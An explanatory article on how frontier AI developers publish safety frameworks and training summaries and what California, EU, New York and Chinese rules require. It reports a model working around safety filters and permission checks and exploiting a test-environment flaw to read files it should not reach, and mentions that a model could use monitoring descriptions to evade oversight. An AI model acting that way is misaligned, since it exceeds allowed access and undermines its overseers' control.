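# Publishing summaries of frontier AI training runs and safety frameworks: accountability, deterrence and the risks of disclosure

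## What a training run is and what developers publish about it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It produces each model in a training run, a long computation on a very large body of data. Developers keep most of what they know about their runs private. Since 2023, a growing number have published safety policies, test results and partial accounts of their training, and the European Union and California now require some of these documents by law. People disagree about how much more should be public, even when they agree that advanced AI is dangerous. Publication lets outsiders check on a developer, but it may also help competitors and attackers, and its effect on the race between companies is uncertain.

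### The stages of a training run

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out some of the harmful content and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company already knows before the computation starts: the planned start and end dates, the amount of computation, the make-up of the dataset, the location of the computing cluster, the capabilities it expects the model to have and the teams that will test for dangerous ones. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Belfield notes that governments used to learn of a powerful new model only when the company announced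 it.

In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can run the model, so they are an obvious target for theft. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but still needs work before it makes a good assistant. Usually only the developer can see how the run is going. Even the developer cannot fully predict the result from the size of the run, so Belfield wants companies to explain how they will watch for surprises during training.

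In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning to reward the outputs it wants and penalise the others. These rewards and penalties can be based on human ratings or on an automatic check, for instance of the answer to a maths problem. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An account of a run that stops at the pretraining data therefore leaves out a growing part of what makes the model capable.

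Testing overlaps with all of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes tests on "snapshots" from various points in training and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also brought in outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who can question a model learns how it behaves, but not necessarily how the company made it.

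Developers do not always release a model after training it. They increasingly use their strongest models internally for coding, AI research and producing training data, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). One training run therefore feeds into the next, and a faulty or compromised model could poison its successor's training data. Outsiders see little of this internal use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed heavy internal use of "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Earlier that year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

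At release, the public can try the model and read the developer's test results, but the developer does not disclose how it built the model. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, deeplearning.ai's article *Behold Mythos!* listed the parameter count (the number of weights), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. Its core is a conditional promise. OpenAI's framework, one of twelve quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sets a "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that crosses this threshold until safeguards have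 sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A current example of a framework is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It includes rules for the company's risk reports, such as what Anthropic may redact (remove before publication) and how outside reviewers get access. The policy sets out Anthropic's commitments but does not report what the company has done.

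Developers publish a system card with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The card also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs that Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety filters or permission checks to finish a user's task. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. A developer can also publish a card without releasing the model generally, as Anthropic did in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to a limited set of partners.

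A training summary describes the run itself without giving the full recipe. The same Fable 5.1 card contains one about a page long. In it, Anthropic names its sources only by type (public web pages, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models), identifies its web crawler and says the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. Longer summaries follow a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has found 80 of these, including one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and keeps a list of them in *GPAI Training Transparency*. They describe roughly what sort of material was used but seldom show whether a particular website was included. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named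 the specific sites it crawled.

In a risk report, a developer sets out its argument about how dangerous its models are, including those it uses only internally. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of these conversations as 133 million.

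An incident report describes a particular failure or misuse after it happens. Developers rarely publish a separate report on a single training incident. They usually describe such incidents in system cards and risk reports, as Anthropic did with the contractor conversations. They report misuse by customers more fully. In a September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) presented cases from the previous nine months in which outsiders had abused its models, and tried to measure how much speed, scale and depth the models had added to each attack.

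### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. A few companies had published frameworks by May 2024, when the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The signatories included American firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also listed Mistral AI from Europe, G42 from the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu from Asia.

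Each signatory agreed to publish a framework. Belfield notes that the companies also agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including "before and during training" where appropriate, and to be open about how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold details where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but they should still share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Much of the later argument about disclosure is in effect about how wide this exception should be.

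By December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six signatories had not, including Mistral and Zhipu, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve developers in September 2026. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is on neither of METR's lists, although AIAL found a training summary for its V4 model.

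The documents have changed much more than the list of companies. Anthropic's framework alone has gone through nine versions, which METR's *Published company policies* archives.

### Four kinds of information

"Transparency" could mean publishing any of at least four things: what a developer promises, what it found, how it trained the model and how it protects the model. People who argue about disclosure often fail to distinguish them, although their risks differ greatly.

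Of the things developers publish, promises carry the least risk of misuse by outsiders. A competitor who reads that OpenAI will hold back a model past a certain threshold learns nothing about how to build one, and an attacker gains little. The risk falls on the developer, who may later have to keep the promise. Developers can limit that risk by wording the promise vaguely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development.

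Publishing findings is more awkward for a company, because a bad test result can embarrass it or expose it to regulators, and rivals can learn from a good one what is now possible.

Knowledge of how to train a model carries a different danger. A competitor who learns algorithmic insights such as the architecture, data methods and reinforcement-learning recipes may be able to train a stronger model for less money, and the developer cannot take those insights back. A competitor learns far less from a run's total FLOP, or from the fact that it used public web pages, than from a working recipe, though Belfield notes that companies regard even their compute totals and training dates as commercially sensitive.

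Attackers benefit most from details of how a model is protected. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use a description of how it is monitored to evade that monitoring. Belfield proposes that a company say publicly whether it considers its security sufficient, and privately tell its government which specific measures it uses and which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it meets.

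A single document can contain several of these kinds of material. In its first Risk Report under the current policy, from February 2026, Anthropic combined an assessment of catastrophic risk with a section on the security of its model weights, and redacted a whole appendix. An objection to publishing training recipes therefore does not count against publishing promises. Nor, if publishing frameworks has proved harmless, is that evidence that publishing recipes would be.

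### Accountability and deterrence

Accountability means that someone can check whether a developer has kept a promise and penalize it if it hasn't. Checking is hard when the promise is vague or can change. Zhu argues that nobody can hold a developer to a standard that it can revise without anyone noticing. Checking is harder still when the developer has all the evidence. The public learned about the contractor conversations because Anthropic wrote about them. For that reason, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the August report as a moderately good sign, presuming that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Someone who has only the published version has no good way to test that presumption.

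An outside assessor with access to unpublished material is better placed to check a developer's claims. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The check worked, but the consequences for Anthropic were modest because METR can damage a company's reputation but cannot fine it. California can now fine large developers that break their own frameworks.

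Facts about a run can also help outsiders check what a company reports. Belfield points out that the run's length, its computation, the size of its dataset and the capability the company expects should be roughly proportional. If a company's figures are out of proportion, outsiders have reason to ask more questions.

Deterrence has two meanings in this debate. The first is deterring a developer from breaking its promises because it expects to be exposed and penalised, which is accountability working in advance. The second is deterring competitors from reckless training. The idea is that if companies and governments can see one another's training runs, anyone tempted to start a dangerous one must expect the others to notice and respond. These two kinds of deterrence require different disclosures. A framework and some evidence of compliance may be enough to make a developer keep its promises,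 but rivals can't learn from them what is running in its data centres this month. Visibility could also intensify a race. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use might push competitors to speed up their own automated research.

### Four positions

Supporters of mandatory publication want the law to make every frontier developer publish its safety framework and a summary of its training, so that anyone can hold it to account. Advocates of open research would make nearly all AI research public, including methods. Advocates of technical secrecy would keep algorithmic insights and security details inside the companies, because even the least careful competitor can use anything they publish. A fourth group favours tiered disclosure. For models used internally, Charnock and colleagues describe this as giving the public high-level or redacted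 summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels.

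## What the law requires developers to publish

Until recently, developers could choose whether to publish a safety framework or an account of their training data. California has required both since January 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies over their disclosures since August 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. All three sets of rules use some form of tiered disclosure, but they differ on what only a government office sees and what a company may leave out.

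### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by moving computation from pretraining to post-training. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties and all of the fines fall on large frontier developers.

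SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore requires no disclosure about bias, copyright or ordinary product faults.

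A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses third parties, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The statute lets the company choose its own thresholds, but the company can be fined for breaking its own rules, which gives legal force to the conditional promises in its framework.

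A developer can change its framework without outside approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require advance notice, so a developer could relax a rule, act under the relaxed rule and justify the change a few weeks later.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to carry out the framework. Developers can publish the required information in a system card instead of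 a separate report.

"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company therefore needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally, as Anthropic said it was doing with "Model 2". Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and tell the Office about. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

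Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury, so a theft of weights that hurts nobody is not in itself reportable. The main exception is deception. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, provided the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

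The public sees little of this reporting. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It can also pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or about a breach of the law.

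Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" group, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking the company's own framework and making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

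### What a developer may redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

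These conditions help outsiders. A reader who sees that a company removed a passage about weight security on cybersecurity grounds at least knows that the passage exists and the company's stated reason for removing it. The five-year rule also preserves evidence for a later investigation. But the clause does not require the developer to send the unredacted version to the Office of Emergency Services or anyone else, and no official approves redactions in advance.

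I think the bigger gap is in what counts as a redaction.

 

A company must describe a removal only if it wrote the text and then took it out. Since the statute requires summaries and descriptions of an approach, the company can instead write a shorter summary from the start and have no removal to describe.

### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this class.

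Under Article 53(1)(d), every provider, including providers of open-source models, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The summary must be public by the time the model reaches the EU market. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks about data from all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment.

The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

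- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data used for that type of content.
- **Licensed data:** the provider says only whether it has licences from rightsholders and whether they cover text, images, video or audio.
- **Other private datasets:** the provider names the main ones only if they are already publicly known, and describes the rest in general terms.
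- **Scraped websites:** the provider names its crawlers, describes how they behave, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data and synthetic data:** the provider says whether it trained on users' data, and from which of its services. It also names any models on the market whose output it trained on.

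Readers learn little about the size of the dataset. For text, a provider ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), a ten-thousandfold range. The template does not ask for the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works. It does ask for the domain list, so a gap in the template does not explain why the AI Accountability Lab found that no crawled sites were named.

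The Commission took trade secrets into account when it chose its questions, whereas California lets each company redact its answers. The Commission said it aimed to give rightsholders and others enough information to exercise their rights while protecting "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Copyright holders are the most obvious beneficiaries, though the Commission also mentions data protection, discrimination, research and competition.

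*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways. A signatory must adopt a safety framework and give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A signatory that has defined risk tiers must also estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, a forecast that SB 53 does not require.

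The Office also receives a Model Report for each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It covers the provider's safeguards and their limits, its security measures and any available reports by independent evaluators. The provider may redact it only where national security law requires. A signatory generally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

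The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards, and the Code's publication measure does not require them to describe what they removed. California's rule on published frameworks is therefore stronger for people without official access, though the EU's is much stronger for regulators.

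The same is true of incidents. Under the Code, signatories have two days to send the Office an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must then follow up with a root cause analysis. A theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if it injures no one, so signatories would have five days to report a theft that California's definition misses.

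These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a training summary. The AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular book or photograph. A rightsholder who wants to know must ask the provider or go to court. The Commission encourages providers to answer these requests voluntarily.

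### AB 2013 and the xAI case

A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, has no computing or revenue threshold. It covers any generative AI system, free or paid, that was released since the start of 2022 and is publicly available to Californians. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer must post documentation of the training data before each release or substantial modification, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026.

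The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The twelve topics it has to address, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists from the court's order, are:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
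4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. the period of collection
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets
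12. whether it used synthetic data

AB 2013 has neither a redaction clause like SB 53's nor a penalty of its own. California would enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company claimed that the law is unconstitutional because it takes its property without compensation by forcing it to publish trade secrets, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

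On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically qualify as trade secrets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), but said xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company that later challenges the law on the same ground will probably have to show what a high-level summary of its own data would give away. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI have already posted disclosures, which won't help xAI.

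The free-speech claim depended on whether the summary is commercial speech, which American states may regulate more freely than political speech. The judge held that it probably is, because it helps customers choose between models. The state must therefore show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. xAI doubted that the disclosures had any value to consumers, but the judge found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from them. On the vagueness claim, the judge noted that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

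The court has not decided whether the law is constitutional. The judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, for instance if evidence showed that the summaries are of little use to consumers. Jones Walker stressed that the court had decided only that xAI did not meet the demanding standard for emergency relief.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in support of the law, which argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about how their systems work. At the hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure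 Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling of 9 November suggests where the limits on mandatory disclosure might be. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the First Amendment probably bars the state from requiring companies to report emissions from their wider supply chains or to publish reports on their climate-related financial risk. The court treated the risk report as a subjective assessment rather than commercial speech.

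Most of AB 2013's topics look like facts about a company's own operations, which helps California defend the law, although the "sources or owners" of data involve third parties. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to challenge because it requires companies to publish their views on catastrophic risk and how they manage it, which is closer to the climate-risk report than to an emissions figure. But SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds and concerns products they sell, and the climate ruling did not deal with AI laws.

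### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk finds that both laws use thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million and require almost the same framework and transparency report. It also finds that both allow redactions on the same grounds and require developers to describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

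RAISE differs from SB 53 mostly in what the state learns and how quickly. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Financial Services. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, and the reports are confidential. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their current and recent owners and renew it every two years. The department can write further rules, whereas SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services only limited rule-making power. Fines under RAISE go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. RAISE has no whistleblower protections.

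Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. SB 53 and RAISE require developers to describe how they use third parties but do not require an audit.

Congress could override much of this. Federal bills such as the FRONTIER Act matter to the states partly because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could write a law that replaces a stronger state standard with a weaker federal one. President Trump has also pressured the states with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

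California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, provided it is at least as strict. After the final RAISE Act was signed, Davis Polk noted that no such standard existed.

### China

In China, developers disclose mainly to the state. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Officials can require the company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how the algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. The regulator publishes lists of registered services and short descriptions of algorithms,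 but not the full filings.

The Measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in mainland China. They also do not require companies to publish a safety framework.

### Who must disclose what

| Law | Who | What | To whom | When | What they may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | Public | In force; material changes within 30 days | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects |
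| SB 53 | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | Transparency report | Public | By deployment | Same grounds |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Full assessment; only a summary is due |
| SB 53 | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; another authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No specific redaction clause |
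| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | All general-purpose model providers | Summary of training content | Public | By market release; older models by August 2027 | Exact data mix, individual works, most details of licensed data |
| EU Code | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Framework and Model Report | AI Office | Framework within five business days of confirmation; report normally by market release | In the Model Report, only what national security law requires |
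| EU Code | Same signatories | Summaries of both documents | Public | Where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| EU Code | Same signatories | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Two to 15 days for the first report | What other EU law requires |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Training-data documentation on twelve topics | Public | Before release or substantial modification | No redaction clause, but only a high-level summary is due |
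| RAISE | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Framework and transparency report | Public | From January 2027 | Same grounds as SB 53 |
| RAISE | Frontier developers; risk summaries and ownership statements from large ones only | Incidents, internal-use risk summaries, ownership statements | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents; every three months for risk summaries; every two years for ownership | Full risk assessments; only summaries are due |
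| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration | When offering the service | Full filings stay out of public view |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its training method. SB 53 and RAISE do not require developers to disclose a model's architecture, its training recipe or even its total FLOP, although that total determines whether the laws apply. AB 2013 comes closest, but it requires only high-level information about data cleaning and synthetic data. The EU template covers the data used in post-training but not how the developer trained on it.

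Regulators can learn considerably more than the public. Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers to document their training methods and main design choices, and the AI Office can request this documentation. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers how to do this. Under the safety chapter, written by Samwald and colleagues, the Office can also request a detailed description of a model's architecture. The Model Report must cover material changes to the risk landscape, such as new architectures that markedly improve efficiency or scaling laws that point to new ways of making models more capable. Advocates of secrecy want to protect these algorithmic insights most, and EU law requires the Office to keep them confidential.

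## The case for mandatory public frameworks and summaries

Supporters of mandatory publication say that the companies training frontier models know what the models can do and how well they have tested them, while legislators, customers and the public know only what the companies tell them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued that democratic decisions about AI are impossible if the public has no idea what the companies are building. Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about that bill, but both supported transparency, which they thought had fewer downsides than other regulation.

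They proposed four measures. A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its safety plan. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety case (its argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe), with redactions where necessary. Finally, the law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. The first measure goes further in timing than SB 53's transparency reports, because the public would hear about a capability when it appears, even if the company never releases the model.

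After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Developers understand their models best, so the state should let them describe the risks and their safeguards, then give other people the means to check those descriptions. The group took no position on any bill, but SB 53 followed its approach three months later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is a guide to putting that approach into practice.

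In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a similar law in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, under which the largest developers would have to publish a framework and a system card. It suggested possible cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It wanted a legal requirement partly because a company can withdraw voluntary disclosures as its models become more powerful. Companies had already become less reliable about publishing. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

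These supporters do not all want the same documents published. Bommasani and colleagues make the fullest case for training summaries. Information about how a company acquired its data can show whether it holds exclusive licences that shut out competitors and whether copyright owners consented. It can also help outsiders judge whether the data might contain child sexual abuse material or text that an attacker planted. Anthropic's proposal does not cover training data, and Kokotajlo and Ball would not make a company explain how it achieved a capability. The argument from accountability is therefore mostly about frameworks and test results.

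### From a published promise to a penalty

Once a developer publishes a promise, anyone can compare it with what the developer does. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes how the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did this with OpenAI. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with SB 53. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers and assign it one of three risk tiers for each: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and accused OpenAI of at least three violations of the law.

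OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no category for loss of control. Whoever is right, the Midas Project could raise the question using only public documents, because OpenAI had made a specific promise and outsiders can see when a tier is missing. A skipped or careless test would have been much harder to find.

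Publication also makes it possible to punish a developer for lying. Anthropic wanted the law to forbid developers from making false statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, and its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would also require them to certify their compliance publicly and name an officer responsible for it. Certification matters because a developer that skips a test and says nothing has not lied. If it has to certify compliance before release, it must run the test, admit that it didn't, or make a false statement that the attorney general can pursue.

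Anthropic's proposal also includes a "30-day right to cure", which could undo much of this. Depending on how legislators wrote the clause, a company could release a model without a promised test, run the test after someone noticed, and pay no penalty.

Employees are the most likely to know that a company skipped a test. But Bommasani and colleagues found that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, and a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. A law that makes the framework binding, or forbids lying about it, turns some breaches of company policy into breaches of law, so employees who report them are legally protected. If the framework is public, they can also point to the exact promise the company broke.

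SB 53 lets employees sue a developer that retaliates against them (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). However, late amendments narrowed the group of people it protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An expert panel convened by Newsom has since recommended adding contractors and former employees.

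Outside experts can find mistakes that a developer made in good faith. Transformer describes an independent analysis of the biology tests that OpenAI published for its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell from the results whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made that criticism if the company had published only its conclusion. Kokotajlo and Ball expect ordinary users to help too, because if a company publishes how it wants a model to behave, users can tell faults from design choices and report the faults.

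A published summary alone does not let outsiders repeat a company's tests. Bommasani and colleagues want many independent people to test models, because they would bring more varied knowledge than the company's own staff and have no commercial tie to it. But they note that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or legal action. They therefore recommend a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers who test models in the public interest.

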